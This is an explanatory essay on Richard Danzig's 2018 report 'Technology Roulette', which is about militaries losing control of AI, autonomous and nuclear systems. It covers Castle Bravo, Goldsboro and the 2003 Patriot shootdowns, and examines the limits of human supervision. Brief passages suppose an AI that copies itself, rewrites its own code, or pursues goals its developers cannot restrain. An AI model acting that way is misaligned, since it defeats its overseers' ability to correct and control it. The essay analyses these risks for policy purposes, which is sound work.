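# Technology Roulette: Richard Danzig's 2018 Report on Militaries Losing Control of Their Own Technologies

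## What the 2018 report argued and who wrote it

In May 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, published *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, wrote the report. He grants that the United States has strong reasons to want better military technology than any potential opponent, but he disputes the belief that such a lead makes the country safe. The technologies that produce the lead also produce accidents, unplanned interactions between systems, and openings for sabotage, so he expects the American national security establishment to occasionally lose control of things it has built.

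Danzig worried most about artificial intelligence, synthetic biology (engineering living things by redesigning their genes) and autonomous systems, which carry out tasks without a person directing each action. For evidence, he drew on the history of older technologies, namely nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems.

The report came out on 30 May, and CNAS held a launch at its Washington offices on 4 June. Danzig addressed his arguments to the national security community, though he hoped they would help anyone trying to control a dangerous new technology. The launch speakers came from that community and included General James Cartwright, a retired vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Jeff Alstott of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and Valerie Browning of DARPA, its Pentagon counterpart. Both agencies fund the kind of new technology that Danzig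 was warning about. Also on 4 June, Freedberg (2018) published a long interview with him in Breaking Defense, *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*. In May 2019, Danzig presented the argument to the Center for the Governance of AI at a University of Oxford seminar, *Technology Roulette*.

### Danzig, CNAS and the policy he was questioning

Danzig is a lawyer who taught contract law at Stanford and Harvard in the 1970s, then worked on manpower, reserves and logistics for four years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. After more than a decade in private practice, he returned to the Pentagon under President Bill Clinton, as under secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and as secretary from November 1998 to January 2001. He later advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign on national security and sat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to *Richard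 Danzig*, a profile by Georgetown University's Berkley Center. By the time of the report, he mainly consulted for the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Richard Danzig* lists IARPA among his clients.

Throughout *Technology Roulette*, Danzig prefers a partial remedy now to a complete one later, as he did in a dispute over vaccines in the 1990s. As under secretary, he pressed the Joint Staff, the officers who support the country's top military commanders, to take biological warfare more seriously and to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some of them objected that the anthrax vaccine had drawbacks and said they would rather wait for one that worked against every biological threat. Danzig had the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg tell them that no such vaccine was coming. He told the story in a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's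 *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, while promoting a paper that urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

Danzig had also chaired the board of CNAS. The institute takes no positions and lets its authors disagree, and several of them were arguing for a bigger American lead. In *While We Can*, Brimley (2015) warned that the US military was losing its hard-won technological advantage. *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018), published in March 2018, two months before Danzig's report, set out how to guarantee American leadership.

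That was also government policy. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what the Pentagon came to call the third offset strategy. An offset here means using technology to counter an opponent's advantage in something else, usually numbers. The first offset countered the larger Soviet army with nuclear weapons, and the second with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. The third was vaguer, but it was meant to keep the United States ahead of Russia and China through AI, autonomy and closer cooperation between people and machines.

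By the spring of 2018 the US military was already developing and using AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), published about five weeks before Danzig's report, described US military AI research in intelligence analysis, logistics, cyberspace operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles. American forces in Iraq and Syria were using algorithms to identify targets faster. So Danzig was writing about programmes that had budgets and users but were still early enough for their designers to change.

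### Two earlier papers

Much of the reasoning in *Technology Roulette* comes from an earlier paper on forecasting, *Driving in the Dark*. In it, Danzig (2011) argued that the Defense Department relies on long-term prediction, that such prediction keeps failing, and that better methods will not fix this. The law required the department to publish a twenty-year forecast every four years. To show how hard such forecasting is, he borrowed an exercise from a US military command. A British strategist in 1900 would have regarded France as the enemy. By 1910 France was an ally and Germany the enemy, and by 1920 Germany had lost a world war and Britain was in a naval race with two of its former allies, the United States and Japan.

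His other examples concerned equipment. Engineers designed American armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, but soldiers had to drive them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs were a constant threat and there was too little infrastructure to keep the Abrams tank supplied with fuel. Systems for detecting a biological attack search the air for a short list of known pathogens, but biotechnology allows an attacker to alter a pathogen or make a new one. He asked how researchers can design a detector when they know that they do not know what it has to detect.

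Danzig recommended that planners keep predicting but also prepare for their predictions to fail. He called for faster decisions (with some deliberately delayed until more was known), factories that can switch products, adaptable equipment, more equipment for short-term use, and more variety and competition among suppliers and services. In 2018 he extended this approach from forecasts about enemies to forecasts about accidents, reasoning that if planners cannot foresee which failure is coming, they should prepare to absorb failures in general.

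The two papers conflict on one point. In 2011 Danzig wanted the military to drastically cut the time between having an idea and fielding it, but in 2018 he wanted designers to give more attention to what happens when a system fails, which usually takes time. The two aims are partly compatible, because if equipment is built for short-term use, nobody has to depend on it for forty years. But a programme manager trying to follow both papers would sometimes have to choose between them.

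The second forerunner, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014), described digital systems as a source of power that leaves its users less secure, and made nine recommendations for living with that. Danzig's aim was to keep cyber insecurity from making the United States unwilling or unable to act on a decision fundamental to its security. He also wanted American officials to talk to Russia and China about the doubt that weak computer systems cast on nuclear command and on warnings of attack (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*). At the paper's launch, he complained that technologists do not understand how people will use their technology and that policymakers do not understand what it has changed (Just Security, *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*).

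Four years later, Danzig used this history to warn against repeating the same sequence with AI. Governments and companies had come to depend on digital systems before they tried to secure them, and he concluded that regaining control at that stage is exceedingly costly and may be impossible.

### The terms

The policy aims for technological superiority, meaning a lead in military technology over every potential opponent. Some of the report's terms for what can go wrong have since taken on other meanings.

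An accident is unintended harm from error or malfunction. The US military once dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina by mistake, though neither detonated. Breaking Defense mentions this incident among its examples.

An emergent effect is an outcome that arises when many parts or systems interact and that no single part was meant to produce. Paul Scharre, the CNAS programme director who hosted the launch of Danzig's report, had illustrated this in Senate testimony three years earlier. He pointed out that one car gets a person from one place to another, but a world full of cars has gridlock and smog (Scharre, 2015).

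Sabotage is deliberate interference by an outsider or insider that turns a system against its owner. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a small civilian example. It learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them taught it to produce racist abuse.

Proliferation is the spread of a technology to other states, groups or individuals, whether they invent it themselves, copy it, steal it or get it from a leak. For example, only the United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, and nine states have it now.

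Loss of control is the broadest of these terms. It covers any case in which a technology does harm, or behaves in ways its makers or owners did not intend, and they cannot stop it in time. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, the largest explosion the United States has ever set off, scientists underestimated the yield, and fallout contaminated more than 600 people. The bomb went off where and when its makers planned, but they could not stop its effects once it had exploded.

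AI researchers now often use "loss of control" more narrowly than Danzig did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which borrows his phrase "technology roulette", uses "loss of control" for a superintelligent AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that they can no longer restrain. Danzig's usage covers that case and many mundane ones.

### The argument, step by step

Danzig's argument in the executive summary has eight steps, though he does not number them. Some are much better supported than others.

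1. Superiority is not security. Superiority compares one country's technology with another's, whereas security depends on everything that can hurt a country, its own equipment included. For this to be more than a point about words, some serious harm must be able to reach the United States however far ahead it is. Danzig's candidates are pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation that another country releases by accident. An American lead would do little to stop any of these at the border.

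2. Complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. A complex system has more parts that can fail together. An opaque one hides its faults even from the people who made it, a novel one has no service record, and an interactive one responds to other systems that its designers may never have seen. All of this is plausible, but the step also needs testing and experience to leave plenty of faults in place. Here aviation is an awkward precedent, because airliners are far more complex than they were in the 1950s and flying in them is far safer. Danzig gave Breaking Defense a reason to expect worse of weapons. Carmakers can try out self-driving software on public roads, but no military exercise fully reproduces what an enemy will do, so a weapon meets some situations for the first time in battle.

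3. Deterrence discourages attacks and does nothing about inadvertence. Deterrence works on a choice: a government that is considering an attack thinks about the punishment and decides against it. Nobody chooses to have an accident, so the threat has no decision to change. This is plainly right about America's own accidents, since no arsenal can frighten its owner's software into working. It is less secure for accidents in other countries. Liability law deters carelessness by making careless people pay, and a government that fears retaliation for an accidental launch has a similar reason to buy better safeguards. Sabotage fits the claim badly, because a saboteur does make a choice and a threat might change it. In announcing the launch, CNAS put the point more narrowly and applied it only to accidents and emergent effects, which seems the better version.

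4. Proliferation follows innovation and hands destructive power to people with weaker safety standards. The atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft all spread beyond the country that had them first. Danzig's wording is strong, though (he has proliferation following "almost invariably" and closely), and the bomb supports only part of it. The Soviet Union tested its own within four years, yet there are nine nuclear powers today where many experts of the 1960s expected dozens. Danzig cites that second fact himself, as evidence that arms control works. The step also needs the new owners to be less careful than the old one. That is easy to believe of a poor state or an armed group and would take some showing for a country with China's resources. Even careful owners add to the number of possible encounters, however: two nuclear powers make one pair that can misread each other, and nine make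 thirty-six.

5. So progress toward superiority raises the risk of losing control. To get here Danzig needs a further premise, that American effort makes dangerous technology arrive sooner or spread further than it otherwise would. If Chinese and Russian laboratories would reach the same inventions at the same time regardless, American restraint would change only what the United States itself has in service. The conclusion is also more modest than it may sound. Danzig writes of "collateral risks", the side effects of pursuing a lead. A lead could cause more accidents and still leave the country safer on balance, if it prevented a war, and nothing in his argument rules that out.

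6. Nobody can reliably estimate how large these risks are. This holds if the past is a poor guide, as it tends to be for machines that have barely any past. It may look odd to claim that a risk is growing and also that no one can measure it, but the two are compatible. A driver who enters fog at full speed knows that the danger has gone up and could not put a number on it. The cost to Danzig comes elsewhere. Without a number he cannot tell an official how much money or speed is worth giving up for safety.

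7. Keeping a human in the loop helps little, and less as time goes on. A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's action or who can stop it. The claim depends on how much that person can find out independently of the machine, and Danzig thinks military planners lean on such supervision far more than they should.

8. The United States can still reduce the damage. Danzig wants the military to plan for accidents, to design systems that fail less badly and recover sooner, and to work with opponents on common safeguards. These measures have to be useful without anyone knowing which accident is coming, and the last of them needs opponents who are willing to take part. His hopes are limited in any case. He sees no way to keep the risks from growing, so success would mean slower growth and smaller disasters.

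The usual justification for seeking military superiority is deterrence, the idea that others will not attack a country with better weapons. Danzig accepts this, but he complains that American planners have put immense energy into guarding against other people's malice and very little into guarding against error. "Error is as important as malevolence," he told Breaking Defense. He added that he would not call the cause stupidity, because the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart and the technology is too complex and opaque for them to understand fully.

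### Which claims events can test

Danzig's central forecast is that accidents, emergent effects and sabotage will happen and will cause the United States to lose control "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". This is easy to test but very unlikely to be proved wrong, because he gives no date, rate or scale, and a handful of mishaps over any period would confirm it. Armed forces have always had mishaps with their machines. A more demanding forecast would be that the new technologies go wrong more often, or do more harm, per system in service or per hour of use than the ones they replace.

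Danzig's claims about proliferation are easier to test. Historians can measure how long after a technology's first use another country copied it, and where the records are open, they can compare the original owner's accidents with those of the imitators. A long delay or an imitator with a better safety record would count against his claims. Researchers can also test his forecast about human supervision by giving operators a machine that sometimes errs and measuring how often they catch the errors.

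It is much harder to say what evidence would refute the claim that overall risk is rising. The number of reported accidents could rise only because there are more machines or because governments have become more honest about accidents, and it could fall because of better secrecy. The worst accidents are also the rarest, so a decade without one would prove little either way. Danzig himself thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risk, and the lack of data that keeps officials from measuring it also keeps them from testing his forecast.

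Other parts of the argument do not depend on later events. Anyone who accepts that accidents can do serious harm has already accepted that superiority differs from security. The claim about deterrence rests mostly on reasoning about choices, but it leaves open the factual question of whether fear of retaliation makes governments more careful with their own weapons.

The recommendations are policy judgements about how much of the effort that now goes into countering enemies should go into preparing for mistakes, and whether the United States should help Russia or China keep better control of their weapons. Accident records are relevant to both questions but don't settle them. An official could accept all of Danzig's forecasts and still refuse to share a safety technique with Moscow, reasoning that it would make Russian weapons more useful as well as more reliable.

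## Nuclear weapons accidents and the limits of estimating risk

Danzig uses the handling of nuclear weapons as his model for controlling newer technologies. Nuclear weapons are also a good test of his claim that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, because American weapons engineers spent decades trying and the government has since declassified much of their work.

### Castle Bravo

The United States set off the Castle Bravo device on 1 March 1954. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

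The usual explanation is that the designers underestimated one form of lithium in Bravo's fuel. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion in a second stage. Bravo's fusion fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons split the lithium to make tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with the deuterium and releases energy and more neutrons. The designers relied on lithium-6 for this, about 40 per cent of the lithium, and expected little from the lithium-7 that made up the rest. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a neutron. This reaction absorbs about 2.5 million electronvolts, whereas the lithium-6 reaction releases 4.8 million, but the tritium from the lithium-7 then fuses and releases several times the energy absorbed. The extra neutrons also split more of the bomb's uranium.

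It is less clear that anyone forgot about lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, describe an interest going back to the 1940s in how neutrons react with both isotopes. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the designers knew about lithium-7 but were unsure how well it would burn. In *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he points out that they were already planning to test it as a fuel, so they must have made some calculations.

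Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the Defense Department. *Castle BRAVO at 70* reports that the Americans evacuated just over 230 people from three atolls, including 28 US military personnel. It was published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets secret records released. The fallout also sickened 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom later died (Pierce, 2024, *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*).

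Kunkle and Ristvet argue against attributing all this to the lithium mistake. Eleven days before the test, Los Alamos had sent the scientists in charge a telegram giving a maximum possible yield as well as a most probable one, and 15 megatons was within the maximum. The scientific commander, William Ogle, kept aircraft back in case the yield was even higher. A smaller explosion would not have spared the islands either. A 7-megaton test in the same series sent its cloud up to 94,000 feet, and within ten minutes the cloud was 45 miles wide, not very different from Bravo's. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency, so neither was disinterested, but they cite the telegram and the cloud measurements.

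The mistaken fallout forecast caused more of the harm. Planners calculated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to drift to Rongelap, the nearest inhabited atoll to the east, and concluded that none should reach it. Debris arrived within hours. The high-altitude winds were about ten degrees off the forecast, an ordinary error that happened to be in the wrong direction. The device also stood on a coral reef, and Wellerstein explains that coral shatters into pieces heavy enough to fall back quickly while still intensely radioactive.

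In 1952 the United States had exploded another large hydrogen device on a coral reef. Many of the planners believed that it had produced very little fallout, but the fallout had blown out over open sea, and the only radiation monitors seem to have been on the islands.

### Goldsboro

The two bombs that fell on North Carolina came from a B-52 that broke up near the town of Goldsboro on 24 January 1961. They were Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each, and the crew had not armed either one. In one of them, nearly every step towards detonation happened anyway. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes the sequence from a 1987 review by Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons:

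1. A pin kept the bomb's electrical generator from starting. Only a horizontal pull could remove the pin, so it could not drop out, but it was on a lanyard so that the crew could pull it from the cockpit. The aircraft twisted as it came apart, and that pulled the pin.
2. As the bomb fell out of the aircraft, a cable came free and the generator began to supply power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
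4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode because one more switch was still set to "safe". That switch needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, and nobody had sent one.

The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. But the crash turned the indicator on its safety switch to "armed". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the same impact wrecked the switch's contacts, which were needed for a detonation. A crash could therefore undo the protection that had saved the first bomb.

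Sandia's investigators reported within weeks that the switch had prevented a detonation. They were worried about the lanyards and wanted the existing programme to remove them to go faster. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, was harsher in a 1969 memo. According to Global News' *US came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, he wrote that one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that the aircraft's breakup defeated two others. Jones concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for bombers that flew with it on alert.

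He may even have given the fourth mechanism too much credit. Wellerstein describes a film that Sandia made for its own staff, in which engineers mention some thirty other incidents where this type of switch had moved to "armed" by accident. One of them says that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, took a darker view, and told colleagues in 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion.

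### The controls that followed

Early atomic bombs were fairly easy to make safe, because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the core built in. These were ready to use at once, and the Air Force wanted some of its bombers permanently ready. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor". Sandia's engineers were less comfortable. They wrote in 1959 that safety was a matter of playing percentages when weapons were at high readiness.

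Wellerstein, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser, writes that a government wants a bomb that always explodes when it gives the order and never explodes otherwise. These aims conflict, because every extra lock that helps prevent an unintended explosion can also interfere with an intended one.

Most of the remedies made an accidental or unauthorised sequence harder to complete. The National Security Archive (2022) describes many of them in its account of a history by William Stevens, who worked on weapons safety at Sandia for some thirty years:

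- Under the two-man rule, no one may be alone with a weapon.
- Coded locks keep anyone without the code from using it.
- A second switch, elsewhere in the cockpit, required another member of a bomber's crew to confirm the intention to release a bomb.
- Environmental sensing devices close the last circuits only when they detect the conditions of real use, such as the launch of a missile. A technician who drops a warhead cannot reproduce those.

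Sandia later combined "strong links" with "weak links." A strong link blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a distinctive signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. A weak link is a part the bomb can't work without. It fails early in a fire, which disables the bomb before the strong link can give way. Designers also began to use explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, and the military required that a detonation starting at any single point in the explosives not produce a nuclear yield. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert after one crashed in Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

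Engineers took years to get their safety recommendations adopted, which matters if nuclear safety is to serve as a model. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed modification or retirement. Its staff brought a board of burned and crushed components to make the point, and some defence officials responded angrily. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but it was 1990 before Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, after pressure from Congress and the *Washington Post*, banned one type of nuclear missile from bombers on peacetime alert.

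Danzig also expects newer technologies to be harder to contain. As he told Breaking Defense, a nuclear weapon cannot think for itself, copy itself or change the code that controls it. AI may do all three, and an edited organism can reproduce and mutate. Sandia's method depended on having a known number of bombs that did not change until someone took them out of service and refitted them. Nobody can recall an organism that is breeding in the wild or a program that strangers have copied. Programs are faster to fix than bombs, which took years to refit. A developer can correct thousands of copies of a program in a day, provided it still controls them.

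Danzig gives another reason, which applies to computers. Commanders don't get information from nuclear bombs when deciding whether to use them, but they get most of their information from computers, including the information they would need to notice that a computer was wrong.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Scholars disagree about what this history shows. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one position in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the operators did not foresee and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly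 that there is no slack in which to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are part of the system's nature, not because they are frequent.

A 1980 accident at Damascus, Arkansas, fits his argument well. A technician servicing a Titan II missile dropped a tool, and the missile later exploded in its silo, killing one person. In *Accidents and the bomb*, Wellerstein (2014) sees Perrow's influence in Schlosser's book about the accident.

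A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, was more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers. Their view, which became known as high-reliability theory, is that these organisations succeed because their leaders put safety first, they have backups for both equipment and people, and they train constantly and learn from small errors. An organisation that does these things can catch a failure before it spreads. The theory's supporters can point to the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation, and to individuals such as the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile warning in 1983.

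The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear operations, and found more support for Perrow's. One of his arguments is that backups can themselves cause accidents. The bomber that crashed in Greenland was a backup for the missile-warning station at Thule. The Air Force kept a B-52 over the station around the clock so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The crash, near the air base, scattered radioactive debris from four hydrogen bombs. If the plane had hit the station instead, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it expected to in a Soviet attack.

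Neither Perrow's theory nor high-reliability theory is easy to refute. Perrow predicts an accident without giving a date, and a high-reliability theorist can always say that an organisation which had a disaster was not reliable enough. The Goldsboro accident is consistent with both theories. One safeguard held, as high-reliability theory would expect, but a single event defeated two others, as Perrow's would.

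The organisations' handling of small errors provides more evidence, because high-reliability theory requires them to learn from such errors. The American record is poor. Wellerstein reports that the Air Force, confident that its bombs were safe, eventually no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident. The engineers, who best understood how a bomb could fail, therefore lacked data that the Air Force thought had little to teach. Problems continued after the Cold War. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly sent six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another, where they sat unguarded for hours. This evidence suggests that Sagan was right about how the organisations behaved, though he could not show that a detonation was bound to follow.

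### What a record of no detonations can prove

The engineers tried to quantify the danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 Sandia report on the acceptable probability of an accidental explosion. A 1959 Sandia study put the chance of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. In the late 1960s, the government's safety experts adopted a standard that the risk of an accidental detonation across a whole arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons should be no greater than one in a million a year.

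Very small numbers like these often come from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a bomb has four safety devices that fail independently, each in one accident out of a hundred. All four then fail in one accident out of a hundred million. But if one device does not work in the air and the breakup of the aircraft defeats two more, the probability that all four fail in that accident is one in a hundred. (These numbers are invented; nobody knows the real ones for the Mark 39.) By the mid-1970s Sandia's reviewers had concluded that for fires, crashes and similar conditions they could not calculate the probability of a detonation, or even show how unsafe a given weapon was. Stevens wrote in 2001 that the risks "cannot ever be really known". These conclusions strongly support Danzig because they come from people who had much better data than he did.

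The other way to estimate the risk is to count past accidental detonations. Senior officials in the 1970s argued that because none had occurred, they could study the problem further and improve the weapons gradually. Their argument depends on how much the absence of past detonations shows about the risk of a future one.

If each trial independently carries the same unknown probability *p* of an accidental detonation, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, and if the real probability were higher, a record with no detonations would be less likely than that. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

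No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in the 81 years since 1945. If each year is a trial, the upper bound on the risk is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year, which would mean an accidental detonation every 27 years on average. The bound is 3/32, or about 9 per cent per accident, if the trials are instead the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's official list.

Neither figure is a best guess. The true risk could be far lower, and the record is consistent with the standard of one in a million a year, but confirming that standard by waiting would take about three million years without a detonation. One in 27 is about 37,000 times one in a million, and the count alone cannot narrow that range. The uncertainty is greater for a new machine, for which the upper bound after three uneventful years is 63 per cent a year (by the exact formula, since 3/*n* is accurate only for larger numbers).

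The assumptions are also doubtful. The years were not alike, since the United States had only a few bombs in 1945 but was flying hydrogen bombs around on alert in the 1960s. The accidents also differed, and some of the early ones involved bombs without their nuclear cores, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. If half of the 32 accidents were of this kind, the upper bound for the others would double to about 19 per cent. The trials were not independent either, because bombs of the same design share the same faults and engineers fix some of those faults after an accident.

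Secrecy also limits these estimates. The Pentagon's list covers only American accidents before 1980, as Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) points out, and Schlosser argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that it contains errors and omits important events. Missing accidents could make the bombs look more dangerous than they are. A government could hardly hide a nuclear explosion in a populated area, so the hidden accidents presumably ended without one. If there were 300 accidents and no detonation, the upper bound on the chance of detonation in an accident would fall to 1 per cent, though accidents would also have been far more common than the public knew.

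Secrecy does more harm by hiding near misses, which are the best evidence available when a disaster has never happened. Sandia knew that the type of switch in the Goldsboro bomb had accidentally armed about thirty times. To calculate a failure rate, its engineers also needed to know how many of these switches had been through similar treatment and stayed on "safe".

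## Automated weapons and the people supervising them

Many of the safeguards on nuclear weapons are physical parts that block a detonation regardless of what anyone believes at the time. For automated weapons, Pentagon officials have tended instead to promise that a human will decide whether to fire, though the machine may find the target. In the executive summary of his report for CNAS, Danzig calls this arrangement "of little and declining benefit".

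His main reason is that weapon crews and commanders alike depend on computers for information. A missile crew sees an approaching missile only as a symbol that a computer has drawn on a screen from radar data. Breaking Defense imagines an AI that blames Russia for a cyberattack on the American power grid when North Korea was responsible. A president could deliberate carefully and still retaliate against the wrong country. The person supervising a weapon may also have only moments to decide and may not understand the system well. Many military operators are newly trained 18-year-olds, and many officers change jobs too soon to become experts. Danzig wants designers to plan for the machine's mistakes from the start, because by the time a decision reaches the operator it is probably too late.

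The Army's Patriot air defence system is a good test of his claim. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years, gives its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can prevent a launch in either mode, but in automatic mode doing nothing is in effect agreeing to fire. Engineers often say the operator is "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second.

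### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower, among friendly aircraft, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another. The Army therefore advised against using the automatic mode at first. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people could not manage each step of an interception quickly enough. After the war, the Army was very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this reliance on automation, but it had no effect. The Army then shortened crews' training and gave the job to less experienced people.

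Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent a coded query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

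If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace. The Tornado's crew had also been relying on a machine. The inquiry concluded that their identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, which the cockpit did not necessarily display. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

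Commanders now wanted a second check before anything fired. Hawley says they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so a Patriot could pick a target but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries wanted to be prepared and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the system was still in automatic mode, that amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor searched with its own seeker for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

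The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a Central Command summary that gives a different account. According to the summary, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command also said that no discipline was warranted, whereas Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley's account seems more informative, because he had studied the boards' documents for the Army and explains how a missile track appeared, which Central Command's summary did not.

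The extra human check failed in both versions. In Hawley's version, the director did not know or did not remember what the order would do. In Central Command's, several people agreed, but they were all reading Patriot screens, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That made another such accident unlikely, but it was a risk because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, though no more came after the change.

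American Patriots engaged eleven targets in that war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. That 18 per cent rate is terrible, but the system was right almost all the time. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, so Patriots mistakenly shot at about one flight in 20,000. Because friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even this tiny error rate produced a large share of false targets. Most crews could have trusted the system throughout the war without engaging a friendly aircraft.

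The board called the missile defence a substantial success overall because none of the nine missiles did any damage. But it concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than skies with many friendly aircraft, and it asked for more operator control. It was also puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the identification equipment after it performed badly in many exercises.

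The operators were the last in a long chain of people. Hawley reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that operational tests had revealed the classification errors, but crew training did not include warnings about them. The official boards criticised the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air.

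Operators have no chance to prevent some failures. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes a Patriot that failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991, which then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made the radar's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding argues that neither normal accident theory nor the rival high-reliability theory covers such cases well, because both concentrate on what happens after a military receives its software. He proposes involving soldiers much earlier, when the software is being designed. This strongly supports Danzig's emphasis on design.

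### Air France 447

In an emergency, automation can also return control to people who are not ready for it. *The Autopilot Problem* (Draeger, 2023) describes how ice blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The autopilot switched itself off, and the computer protections that would have prevented a stall went off as well. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and all 228 people on board died.

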